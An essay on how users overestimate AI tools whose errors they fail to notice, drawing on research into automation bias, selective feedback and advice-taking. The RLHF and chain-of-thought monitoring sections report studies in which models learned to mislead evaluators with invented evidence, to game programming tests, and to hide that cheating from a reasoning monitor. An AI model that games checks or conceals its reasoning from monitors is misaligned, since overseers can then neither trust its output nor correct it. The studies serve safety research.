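Ryser and colleagues also cite experiments in which people put more trust in fluent, well-structured answers, whether or not the answers were true. References also increased trust, even when they were irrelevant or invented, at least until someone looked them up. An invented reference can therefore make a user less likely to check the claim it is attached to, although invented references are among the easiest errors to expose.

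The length of an explanation also affects how much people trust an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants how likely a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were to be correct. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

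The researchers distinguish this overconfidence from a second problem, the discrimination gap, which is the difference between how well people can separate a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones and how well the model's own internal confidence does so. Discrimination matters more for noticing errors. A user who is 80 per cent confident in every answer from a model that is right 80 per cent of the time has the right confidence on average, but cannot tell which answers to check.

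When Steyvers and colleagues reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed, so people do respond to expressions of doubt when the doubt is informative. The model's internal confidence was a better guide to its errors than the original text that users read. UC Irvine (2025) describes the problem as a mismatch between what language models know and what people think they know.

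The confidence a model states in words can also be too high. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports on a study in which people and four language models estimated how well they would do at trivia questions, predictions of football games and Academy Awards, and a picture-guessing game. Both groups tended to overestimate their performance. These results may not hold for later models, but a user who checks only the answers a model marks as doubtful will miss any errors in the rest.

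### What people expect to find

People are more likely to report noticing an AI's errors when they have been told to expect some. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with the help of a biased AI. Afterwards, 93 per cent of those who had received information about AI error said they had detected errors, compared with 81.6 per cent of those who had not. But the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong, 24.4 and 20.5 per cent, did not differ significantly. The warning may have helped people notice errors or made them more willing to say that they had.

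Expectations can also affect how people respond to an obvious discrepancy. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise already graded 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct. The grade was too harsh in one version, where four correct answers merited an 8, and too lenient in the other, where one correct answer merited a 2. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and half that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

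The researchers measured how far the teachers' grades were from the fair grade. Keeping the 5 would give a gap of 3 points. When the grade was too harsh, the average gap was about 1.4 points if it was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 if it was labelled as an AI's. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22 per cent of the gap under the human label. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

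Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes this as teachers being less likely to correct harsh grades from an AI. However, the study measured the size of the remaining gap, so the result could mean that fewer teachers made corrections or that they made smaller ones. When the harsh grades came from humans, teachers still closed only a little more than half of the gap on average, which suggests that any existing grade shifted their own grades towards it.

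The teachers had a checklist showing which answers were right, although the study's title suggests that they missed the errors. Goulas and colleagues accept that their estimates capture deference to the source in a task where the fair grade was easy to work out. In terms of the formula, the teachers had made the check and had the evidence in front of them, but their willingness to treat the discrepancy as an error differed. Someone who thinks a system is competent may assume there was a reason for a strange result, and so not count it as an error.

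It is less clear why only harsh grades had this effect. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, said of the AI that "when it's being strict, people read that as competence". In the paper's statistical analysis, a higher opinion of the AI's ability accounts for about 73 per cent of the effect on harsh grades. Yet the paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the human's for both harsh and lenient grades, though the difference was smaller for harsh ones. These statements are hard to reconcile. The teachers also gave their opinions after grading, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

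Deference seemed strongest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology. These differences are uncertain, but the study found no evidence that familiarity with technology makes people better at catching an AI's errors.

### Why people stop checking

Even an obvious error goes unnoticed if nobody looks at the output. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran the classic experiments on this problem, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

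After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine changed in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed, so they were able to see the failures and *r* was high. They missed failures in the constant routine because steering and fuel management competed for their attention, and a routine that always behaved the same way gave them little reason to check it.

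Most people who use AI at work do so because they have other things to do. A test in which participants only look for the AI's mistakes will therefore probably overestimate how many they would find at work.

Someone who divides their attention as well as possible will still miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove carelessness. Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and complacency*, argue that an operator is complacent only if they check less often than they should, given the other demands on their time. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher would have to work out the best rate of checking and show that people fell below it.

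*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews this research alongside research on automation bias, and describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. People make an *omission error* when they fail to act on a problem because the aid did not report it, and a *commission error* when they follow a wrong recommendation, sometimes despite evidence against it. Complacency mainly lowers *c*. Automation bias can lower *r* as well, because people may look at contrary evidence and give it too little weight.

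Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency and automation bias in both experts and beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. They concluded that the two problems overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. If they are right, telling people to be careful will help little when they have too much else to attend to.

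Two surveys cited by Ryser and colleagues suggest that many people rarely check what generative AI produces. In a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66 per cent of employees said they relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy EY, fewer than a third of users said they regularly verified AI-generated content. Both figures are self-reported, and neither measures the share of outputs that go unchecked. Some of the unchecked output, such as suggested project names, may not have needed checking.

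Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) measured users' behaviour in 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in January 2026. In about 12 per cent of them, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format. But they were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

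One explanation is that people assume work that looks finished is finished. Anthropic also suggests that factual accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing the look of a web page, and that users may test code or show a draft to a colleague outside the chat, where the company cannot see it. The comparison also does not show that polish caused the difference, since people who ask for a document may differ from people who ask a question. Still, the largest of the three drops was for missing context, which is also the hardest of these faults to see in a document that looks complete.

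### When skipping a check is reasonable

Checking takes time, so it would be foolish to check everything. Suppose *q* is the user's estimate of the chance that an output contains an error, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *k* is the effort a check takes, in the same units as *L*. If the check always works, it is worth making only when *qL* is greater than *k*.

Suppose it takes two minutes to look up a citation and an hour to fix an invented one. A user who thinks that 2 per cent of the tool's citations are invented expects to lose an average of 1.2 minutes for each one left unchecked, so it makes sense to skip the check. If the user thinks the rate is 5 per cent, the expected loss is three minutes, and the check is worthwhile.

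Many checks catch an error only some of the time, and the condition then becomes *qrL* > *k*, where *r* is the chance that the check reveals an error that is present. Suppose that comparing a summary with its source documents takes three hours and reveals a slant half of the time, and that a slanted summary does as much harm as losing 20 hours of work. The comparison is worthwhile only if the analyst thinks that more than 30 per cent of the summaries are slanted. An analyst who has never noticed a slant will put the chance much lower and will reasonably decide not to compare.

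If 40 per cent of the summaries are in fact slanted, the analyst has used a sensible method but made the wrong decision. The analyst misjudged *q* by estimating it from the few errors that rare and weak checks exposed.

The calculation also leaves out what users learn from a check about how often the tool is wrong, which helps them decide how much to check in future. An occasional check can therefore be worth making even when it takes more effort than the single output justifies, especially with a new tool. However, users learn only about the kinds of errors the check can reveal.

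### How testing and training select the errors that remain

Developers look for errors before releasing a system and remove many of those they find, which changes the mix of errors that remain. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in a thousand answers, 60 obvious and 40 subtle. If evaluators notice 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 5 per cent of the subtle ones, and the developers fix every error the evaluators notice, 6 obvious errors and 38 subtle ones remain.

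| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total | Share that evaluators would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fixing | 60 | 40 | 100 | 56% |
| After fixing | 6 | 38 | 44 | 17% |

The model now makes fewer than half as many errors. But most of the remaining errors are subtle, and a user with the same abilities as the evaluators would notice only about one in six. The model will look even better than it is, because noticeable errors have fallen from 56 to about 7 in a thousand answers.

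Training on human approval can increase the number of subtle errors. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, evaluators rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they prefer. Suppose evaluators approve of all correct answers, 95 per cent of answers with a subtle error and 10 per cent of those with an obvious one. Replacing an obvious error with a correct answer then raises approval by 90 percentage points, while replacing it with a subtle error raises approval by 85. On hard questions, where correct answers are difficult to produce, training may therefore turn obvious errors into subtle ones, even if no one intends this and the evaluators do their best.

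Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found early experimental evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make models better at convincing people without making them better at the task. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared their judgements with the known answers. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 points for the programs after the models were trained.

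The answers suggest how this happened. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but false. Their faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. The models were small by current standards, and the evaluators had little time. They would presumably have caught more errors with more time or better tools, so the size of the effect is not a guide to today's commercial systems. But the incentive exists for models of any size wherever evaluators approve answers whose errors they cannot see.

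A later experiment at OpenAI found a similar effect when the evaluator was a machine. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a model that wrote out its reasoning before it answered. During training on programming tasks, the model sometimes found ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. A second model monitoring it could often detect this by reading the reasoning, where the plan to cheat was stated openly.

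The researchers then penalized the model during training whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. This removed some of the cheating. With enough of this training, though, the model still cheated at a high rate but no longer mentioned the plan in its reasoning, so the monitor missed it. The researchers advised developers not to apply strong training pressure to a model's written reasoning, even if the model performs worse as a result, so that the monitor can still detect cheating that the rest of the training fails to remove.

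## How unnoticed errors come to count as successes

A user who finds nothing wrong with an AI tool's output will usually treat it as correct. The user therefore counts any missed error as a success, and a tool whose errors are hard to notice can seem more reliable than it is.

Let *e* be the tool's true error rate and *d* the noticing rate. The user notices errors in a share *e* × *d* of all outputs. If the user counts every other output as correct, then over many outputs

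estimated accuracy → 1 − *ed*

The true accuracy is 1 − *e*, so the user overestimates it by *e*(1 − *d*), the share of outputs with an error that the user missed.

A hypothetical analyst has used 500 outputs from each of two tools. Most of Tool A's errors are easy to notice, such as invented sources, while most of Tool B's are omissions and slants.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate (*e*) | 10% | 20% |
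| Noticing rate (*d*) | 80% | 10% |
| Errors in 500 outputs | 50 | 100 |
| Errors the analyst notices | 40 | 10 |
| Errors the analyst misses | 10 | 90 |
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Apparent accuracy | 92% | 98% |

B is the worse tool but looks much more reliable than A. It would have to be wrong in 80 per cent of its outputs to look as unreliable as A. An analyst who chose B on this evidence would pass on nine times as many unnoticed errors as with A, because the analyst can correct most of A's mistakes before they reach a briefing.

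### Why more experience does not help

When unnoticed errors count as successes, collecting more evidence makes the analyst more confident in the wrong figure, whereas it would correct an estimate that was off because of ordinary bad luck.

Modelling the analyst's belief about tool B's accuracy with a beta distribution shows how this happens. Suppose the analyst starts with no idea how accurate the tool is, so that every accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent seems equally likely. This is the uniform distribution, Beta(1,1). After ten outputs the analyst will probably have noticed no errors. Counting all ten as successes gives Beta(11,1), whose central 95 per cent runs from about 72 to 99.8 per cent. This wide range still includes the true accuracy of 80 per cent.

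After 500 outputs and 10 noticed errors, the distribution is Beta(491,11), and the range has shrunk to roughly 96 to 99 per cent, which is far from the true figure. After 5,000 outputs and 100 noticed errors, the range would be about 97.6 to 98.4 per cent. The analyst has used Bayes' rule correctly throughout, but the record counts 90 per cent of the tool's errors as successes.

A late discovery also has little effect on the estimate when the record is long. If the analyst notices an error in output 501, the estimate falls only from 97.8 to 97.6 per cent. That small drop is appropriate for an error of the kind the analyst always notices, but too small for an omission that came to light by chance, for instance because a colleague knew about the missing interview. Such a discovery is evidence that the noticing rate is low, which casts doubt on the 490 outputs already counted as correct. The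 analyst should recheck some of them.

### Many error rates fit the same count

The analyst's count cannot reveal *e* and *d* separately. If errors are independent, the number of noticed errors in 500 outputs follows a binomial distribution with probability *ed*, and only this product affects the chance of any particular count. Ten noticed errors are therefore equally likely under all of these conditions:

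| True error rate | Noticing rate | Expected noticed errors in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 10 |
| 4% | 50% | 10 |
| 20% | 10% | 10 |
| 100% | 2% | 10 |

Statisticians call this problem *non-identifiability*. With more outputs, an analyst could estimate the product more precisely but could never separate it into its factors. An analyst who starts with a belief about *d* can still estimate *e*, but the count is not a good test of that belief.

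The count does set a lower limit on the true error rate. If an analyst has noticed errors in 2 per cent of a tool's outputs over a long period, the tool's true error rate is probably not much below 2 per cent. This holds only if the analyst never rejects a correct output by mistake. Let *f* be the share of correct outputs that the user mistakes for errors. The apparent error rate is then *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*. With *f* at 5 per cent, tool B's apparent accuracy falls from 98 to 94 per cent, which is closer to the truth only because the correct outputs the user rejected partly offset the errors the user missed.

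### How checking less makes a tool look better

Since the noticing rate *d* depends on how often the user checks, a change in the user's habits can look like a change in the tool. If the analyst checks half as many of tool A's outputs as before, *d* falls from 80 to 40 per cent, the apparent error rate falls from 8 to 4 per cent, and apparent accuracy rises from 92 to 96 per cent.

Counting unnoticed errors as successes can drive the loop that Lee and See describe between high trust and reduced monitoring. A user who checks less finds fewer errors, and so has a reason to check even less.

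A simple rule shows how far the loop can go. The analyst starts by checking 80 per cent of tool A's outputs, and each check catches any error present. After each batch of 500, the analyst sets the next checking rate at five times the error rate seen in that batch. This looks prudent because the analyst checks more when the tool seems worse.

| Batch | Outputs checked | Errors noticed | Apparent accuracy |
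|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 40 | 92% |
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 96% |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 98% |
| 4 | 50 | 5 | 99% |

The tool has made 200 errors in 2,000 outputs, and the analyst has noticed 75. If the analyst set the checking rate at ten times the apparent error rate instead of five, it would stay at 80 per cent. With any lower multiplier, it would shrink with each batch.

The analyst could have avoided this mistake by dividing the errors noticed by the outputs checked. The result is 10 per cent in every batch, which is the true error rate. This works only if the analyst randomly chooses which outputs to check and remembers how many there were. People are probably more likely to remember the errors they found than how many outputs they checked.

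Dividing the number of errors found by the number of checks does not help with tool B's errors if checking misses them. If 100 of its 500 summaries are slanted, an analyst who reads them all but recognises a slant only one time in ten will find 10 errors in 500 checks.

### When outcomes arrive for only some cases

In 1978, the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth studied the related problem of how people can remain confident in their own judgement even when it is poor. They modelled how people gain and keep confidence in their judgement, taking into account their experience and the frequency and importance of positive and negative feedback.

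Hiring shows how this can happen. An employer has 100 applicants, 70 of whom could do the job, and chooses 20 with a test that is no better than drawing lots. On average, 14 of the 20 hired will succeed, and 56 of the 80 rejected would have succeeded too, which is 70 per cent of each group. The employer never sees the rejected applicants at work, so cannot compare the two groups and may take the 70 per cent success rate among those hired as evidence that the test works.

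Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of predicting acute coronary syndrome from electrocardiograms, calls it *verification bias*. Estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they select for a definitive examination.

If a test flags 60 of 100 ill patients, and doctors examine everyone it flags but only one in ten of the others, they will confirm the 60 flagged cases and find about 4 of the 40 it missed. The test then seems to have caught 60 of 64 cases, or 94 per cent, when it caught 60 per cent. This record doesn't count the other 36 patients as misses, just as the analyst's record doesn't count tool B's unnoticed errors. A machine-learning model can have the same problem, because developers may train and evaluate it on the cases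 with a confirmed diagnosis. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* cites earlier work in which testing some patients more than others produced systematically biased training data.

### What people remember when they see no outcome

The formula 1 − *ed* holds only if the user counts outputs with no noticed error as correct. A careful user might instead leave them out of the record. Psychologists have tested what people do in a more general setting.

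Elwin, Juslin, Olsson and Enkvist proposed in 2007 that a person who receives no feedback on a case stores it in memory with the outcome that seemed most likely. They called this *constructivist coding*. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) reports three experiments that support the hypothesis. Participants learned from feedback that was missing for some cases, depending either on their own decisions or on the outcome. The researchers then used a standard model of memory, in which people judge a new case by its similarity to stored ones, to compare hypotheses about how people store cases without feedback.

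Storing the most likely outcome is very different from storing its probability. A user might verify ten outputs from a tool, find nine correct, and then accept 100 more without learning whether they were right.

| How the user treats the 100 unverified outputs | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| Credits each with 0.9 of a success | 99 of 110, or 90% |
| Stores each as correct, the most likely outcome | 109 of 110, or 99% |

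The user's confidence rises by nine points in the last row without any new information. The same habit lowers confidence in a tool that starts poorly. If only four of the first ten outputs were correct, an error is the most likely outcome, and storing the next 100 outputs as errors would lower the estimate to 4 per cent.

Lebiere and colleagues' memory model, which estimates reliability from stored outcomes, would react similarly. Participants in their search task had to find the target themselves, so a wrong pointer soon became obvious. Without that check, the model would need a rule for missing outcomes, and counting them as successes would raise its estimate of the assistant's reliability.

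Neither line of research directly shows that users of AI tools count unverified outputs as successes. The constructivist experiments were about learning in general, and a person who has just found a serious error in a tool's output may be more suspicious of the outputs they cannot verify.

### Giving up on a good tool too early

Selective experience can also keep trust too low. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*. People and organisations learn by repeating what has worked, so they stop trying an option that disappoints them at first and never find out if it was better than it seemed. Denrell and March showed that this biases them against options that initially look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones.

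Suppose 100 people try a tool that is right 80 per cent of the time. On their own, they would be right 70 per cent of the time, and each of them stops using it as soon as its record falls below that level. About 20 will see it fail on the first use and leave. Another 16 will leave after the second use, with a record of one success in two, and 13 more after the third. By then, almost half will have abandoned a tool that was more accurate than their own judgement.

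People who have good luck with a tool at first overestimate it, but they keep using it, and later failures lower their opinion. This correction works only if they notice the failures. When the tool has a bias they don't notice, an overestimate can last as long as an underestimate.

The two tools from the start of this section show how these effects combine. A user has a 57 per cent chance of noticing at least one error in tool A's first ten outputs, and an 18 per cent chance with tool B. A user who drops any tool after noticing an error in those outputs is therefore about three times as likely to drop A, the better tool, as to drop B. Users who keep B will then have little reason to change their minds.

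More patience reduces the hot stove effect. If the 100 users had waited for ten outputs before judging the tool, only about 12 would then have given it up. But Denrell and March point out that patience also makes people more likely to persist with poor options. If the tool were right only 60 per cent of the time, patient users would still use it for all ten outputs, and about 38 of 100 would then keep it. Under the impatient rule, no more than 22 would still be using it after three outputs.

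### Advisers that were always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much people learn about an AI adviser when nobody tells them whether it was right. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

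In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers assigned it an answer to defend in each conversation and allowed it to lie. Depending on the condition, it defended the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of them and disagreed in the other two, so agreement didn't indicate whether it was accurate. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant adopted its answer. Participants who received feedback saw the correct answer after each conversation.

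The percentages below show how many participants adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, according to the adviser's record in the first four.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Language model | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
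| 3 | Language model | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Experiment 1 had 123 undergraduates and Experiment 2 had 128. The final question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the researchers estimated that in Experiment 1 about 40 per cent would have changed their answer by chance. Participants who received feedback followed the adviser with a perfect record much more often than the one that had always been wrong, but the adviser's record made no difference to those who received none.

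Because the researchers ran these experiments at different times, the two groups of students might have differed in other ways. Experiment 3 removed this doubt by randomly assigning 420 undergraduates to receive feedback or not. The adviser's task was also harder, because it now had to argue against correct answers that participants had given with 95 per cent confidence on average. The pattern was the same. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong succeeded slightly more often than the reliable one, but this difference was not statistically significant. Feedback did have a statistically significant effect on how much the adviser's record mattered.

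Some participants in Experiment 3 received only a one-line hint giving the adviser's answer. With feedback, 25 per cent followed hints from a source that had always been right, and 6 per cent followed hints from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent. People could therefore learn from a simple record of right and wrong answers, without conversation. Conversation made the advice more persuasive whatever the adviser's record.

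Feedback did not fully protect the participants in Experiment 1. After watching the adviser fail four times out of four, 61 per cent still adopted its answer to a question they were unsure about. They rated it 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. Many of them therefore relied on an adviser they did not trust.

### Human advisers and the figures in the abstract

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues recruited adults in the United States and compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers. The human advisers were other participants, who also had to defend an assigned answer. All 263 decision-makers received feedback. A perfect record raised the model's success rate in the final conversation to 90 per cent, from 55 per cent with a record of two right answers in four. Human advisers gained only six percentage points, which was not a significant difference.

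The paper's abstract also reports that participants trusted language models 83 per cent of the time and people 65 per cent of the time. Those figures pool all five conversations in Experiment 4, including the ones where the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. They are not comparable with the abstract's 67 and 21 per cent, which come from the final conversations of Experiment 3, where the adviser always disagreed.

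The human advisers may have benefited less from a good record because they explained their answers badly. Even when they were defending the correct answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for GPT-5. The experiment therefore compares a well-informed model with members of the public, and a doctor or an engineer with a good record might have benefited more. The experiment also had no group without feedback, so it does not show whether unreliable human advisers would keep their influence as the model did.

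In participants' first conversation with the model, before it had any record, 83 per cent of those it disagreed with adopted its answer, compared with 50 per cent for human advisers. A perfect record did not significantly raise the model's rate in the planned comparison. A later comparison, which adjusted for how often the adviser was defending the correct answer, showed an increase from 74 to 90 per cent. The researchers concluded that trust in these models mostly starts high and falls when people see evidence of errors.

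### Suspecting an error without holding it against the adviser

The participants without feedback could detect some false advice. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when the adviser disagreed with them, 83 per cent accepted its answer if it was always right, compared with 53 per cent if it was always wrong. Their earlier confidence about these questions gave them some basis for resisting. Yet in the fifth conversation they followed both advisers equally.

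Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. This caution is understandable, because 45 per cent of the answers they gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. Without the correct answer, they could not be sure whether a disagreement was due to the adviser's error or their own.

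In the formula, *d* must therefore mean the share of errors that users recognise firmly enough to count. A passing doubt may protect a user from one piece of bad advice without changing their count of the tool's errors. Participants' ratings of how often the adviser had said incorrect things, on a scale from 1 to 7, fit this reading. With feedback, the average ratings were 3.0 for the adviser that was always right, 4.6 for the one that was right half of the time and 5.6 for the one that was always wrong. Without feedback, they were 3.0, 4.0 and 4.0, so people could tell that something was wrong with the unreliable advisers, but not that one was wrong twice as often as the other.

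Earlier researchers found that people can sometimes judge advisers without feedback. Jones and colleagues describe experiments by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which advisers estimated the dates of historical events. Someone who roughly knows when the US constitution was signed will recognise 1450 as a very poor estimate. People choosing between two answers have no such clue, and a fluent explanation can make the wrong answer sound plausible. In other experiments, people used an adviser's confident agreement with them as a substitute for feedback. The design of the new experiments prevented this.

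The evidence that people don't penalize an adviser's poor record when they get no feedback comes entirely from undergraduates at one American university. They earned nothing extra for correct answers, and might have examined the advice more carefully if they had stood to lose something by being wrong. They also had only five conversations, lasting little more than a minute on average in Experiment 1, whereas someone who uses a tool for months has more chances to see the consequences of its errors.

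The instruction to persuade makes the result harder to apply to ordinary use. When a model is told to defend a falsehood, its errors may be harder to notice than accidental ones. But an adviser that is always wrong should be much easier to detect than one with a slight bias. Participants failed to detect the adviser that was always wrong without feedback, so they seem unlikely to have detected a bias that affected one answer in five.

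### Correcting for the errors one does not see

A user who knows that some errors go unnoticed can correct for them instead of accepting 1 − *ed* as the tool's accuracy. Dividing the share of outputs with a noticed error by the noticing rate, *d*, gives an estimate of the true error rate. For tool B this is 2 per cent divided by 0.10, or 20 per cent. But the user needs a value for *d*, and the estimate is very sensitive to it, falling to 4 per cent if the user believes *d* is 50 per cent and rising to 40 per cent if they believe it is 5 per cent.

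Users cannot estimate *d* from their own records, because those records don't include the errors they missed. Someone else has to find those errors, or the user has to find them by another method. If a colleague compares 50 of tool B's summaries with the original documents and finds ten slanted ones, of which the analyst had noticed one, the analyst's first estimate of *d* is 10 per cent. This estimate is rough because it is based on few cases, but it is much better than assuming that the analyst notices every error.

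Companies can make such estimates routinely. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a system that uses a vision-language model to screen online content for quality problems. Reviewers label most of the items it refers to them, but see only a sample of those it passes automatically. The operators know each item's chance of selection, so they can weight it by one divided by that chance. If reviewers find 90 problem items among the referrals, and two more in an audit of one in 50 of the passed items, those two represent about 100. The system has then missed about 100 of 190 problem items, or 53 per cent. Without weighting, the estimate would be 2 of 92, or 2 per cent.

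Even a good estimate of *d* would not fully predict what users believe, because people do not weigh every noticed error equally. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked participants to review the output of a simulated system that located objects in images. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected it by adjusting the box around the object. Those who made corrections thought the system was significantly less accurate and trusted it less. All groups thought it was getting worse over time, although its accuracy was constant. Correcting an error by hand may make it more memorable, or the extra work may make it more annoying.

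In two further experiments, participants reviewed a system that sorted texts by topic, and some of them adjusted its list of the most relevant words. Which words are most relevant is partly a matter of opinion. The corrections had no effect on trust or perceived accuracy, and all groups thought the system was improving, although it was not. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected people to react less negatively after making this kind of correction, because they would see it as fitting the system to their own way of thinking. Participants may also have found fewer results that they could confidently call errors. In that case, a constant error rate would look like improvement as their doubts faded, and reviewing more results would not have corrected that impression.

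## Judging a system by whether it agrees with you

People who never learn the correct answers can still compare a tool's answers with their own, and they are likely to think well of the tool if the answers usually match. This can be a sensible way to judge a tool, but it fails badly when the user and the tool make the same mistakes.

Suppose each question has two possible answers. The user is right with probability *a* and the tool with probability *b*. Their errors are independent, meaning that the tool is no more likely to be wrong when the user is wrong than when the user is right. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

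agreement rate = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019) uses this formula to explain how people might judge advisers without feedback. For a user who is right 70 per cent of the time, the formula gives an agreement rate of 0.30 + 0.40*b*. A tool that is right 60 per cent of the time will agree with this user on 54 per cent of questions, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time will agree on 66 per cent. The user can therefore tell which tool is better without knowing any of the correct answers.

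The agreement rate understates how accurate a good tool is. Even a perfect tool would agree with this user only 70 per cent of the time, because it would disagree whenever the user was wrong. Users who know their own accuracy can correct for this by rearranging the formula:

*b* = (agreement rate − (1 − *a*)) / (2*a* − 1)

An agreement rate of 0.66 then gives 0.36/0.40, or 90 per cent.

The method works only if the user does better than chance. Someone who guesses will agree with every tool half the time. Someone who is right 55 per cent of the time will agree with the two tools on 51 and 54 per cent of questions, a difference that is easy to miss. A user who does worse than chance will agree with the better tool less often than with the worse one.

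Judging by agreement is also slow. Suppose the user who is right 70 per cent of the time wants to tell a tool that is 60 per cent accurate from one that is 90 per cent accurate. The user will agree with the first tool 54 per cent of the time and the second 66 per cent of the time. By the sample-size formula used earlier for the hiring tool, detecting that difference takes about 260 questions per tool. If the user had the correct answers and could measure accuracy directly, it would take about 30.

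### Giving more weight to confident answers

Users can learn faster if they consider how sure they are. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people use their own confidence in place of feedback. If someone is 80 per cent sure of an answer, and that confidence is justified, an adviser who disagrees has a 20 per cent chance of being right. The person therefore credits the adviser with 0.2 of a success instead of none. When the person is purely guessing, the adviser gets half a success whether or not the two agree.

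Suppose the 70 per cent user is right 90 per cent of the time on half of the questions, guesses on the other half, and knows which are which. Each tool is as accurate on one half as on the other. Both tools agree with the user's guesses half of the time. On the other questions, the weaker tool agrees with the user 58 per cent of the time and the better one 82 per cent. If the user ignores the questions they guessed on, they can tell the tools apart after about 110 questions, including the ignored ones, instead of 260.

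Users can also use confidence to recognize that an adviser is more accurate than they are, which they cannot do by simply counting agreements. If their errors are independent, the adviser will never agree with the user more often than the user is right.

Pescetelli and Yeung tested these ideas with a visual task. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, chose the one with more dots and rated their confidence. They then heard a recorded adviser's opinion and could revise their answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each participant was right about 71 per cent of the time. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the others received no feedback on individual answers. The researchers measured trust through ratings and influence (how far the advice shifted a participant's answer).

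In the first experiment, 46 participants had four advisers whose errors were independent of their own. Two advisers were right 80 per cent of the time and two 60 per cent. Participants trusted the accurate advisers more and moved further toward their advice. They also preferred advisers whose confident answers were always right. Participants with and without feedback did not differ significantly.

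This is good evidence that people can tell better advisers from worse ones without feedback, although only 23 people received no feedback. Among them, accurate advisers had significantly more influence, but the difference in trust ratings was not significant (*p* = 0.07). The result may help explain why an adviser's record made no difference without feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments, where every adviser agreed with the participant equally often.

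### When the tool shares the user's errors

People's judgments are often not independent of their advisers' because both rely on the same information. An analyst who trusts official statistics will make many of the same mistakes as a tool that gives too little weight to interviews contradicting those statistics.

The table compares two tools over 100 questions, of which the user answers 70 correctly. The first tool's errors are independent of the user's, while the second tool makes most of the same errors as the user.

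| | Independent tool | Tool that shares the user's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 68 |
| Only the user right | 7 | 2 |
| Only the tool right | 27 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 23 |
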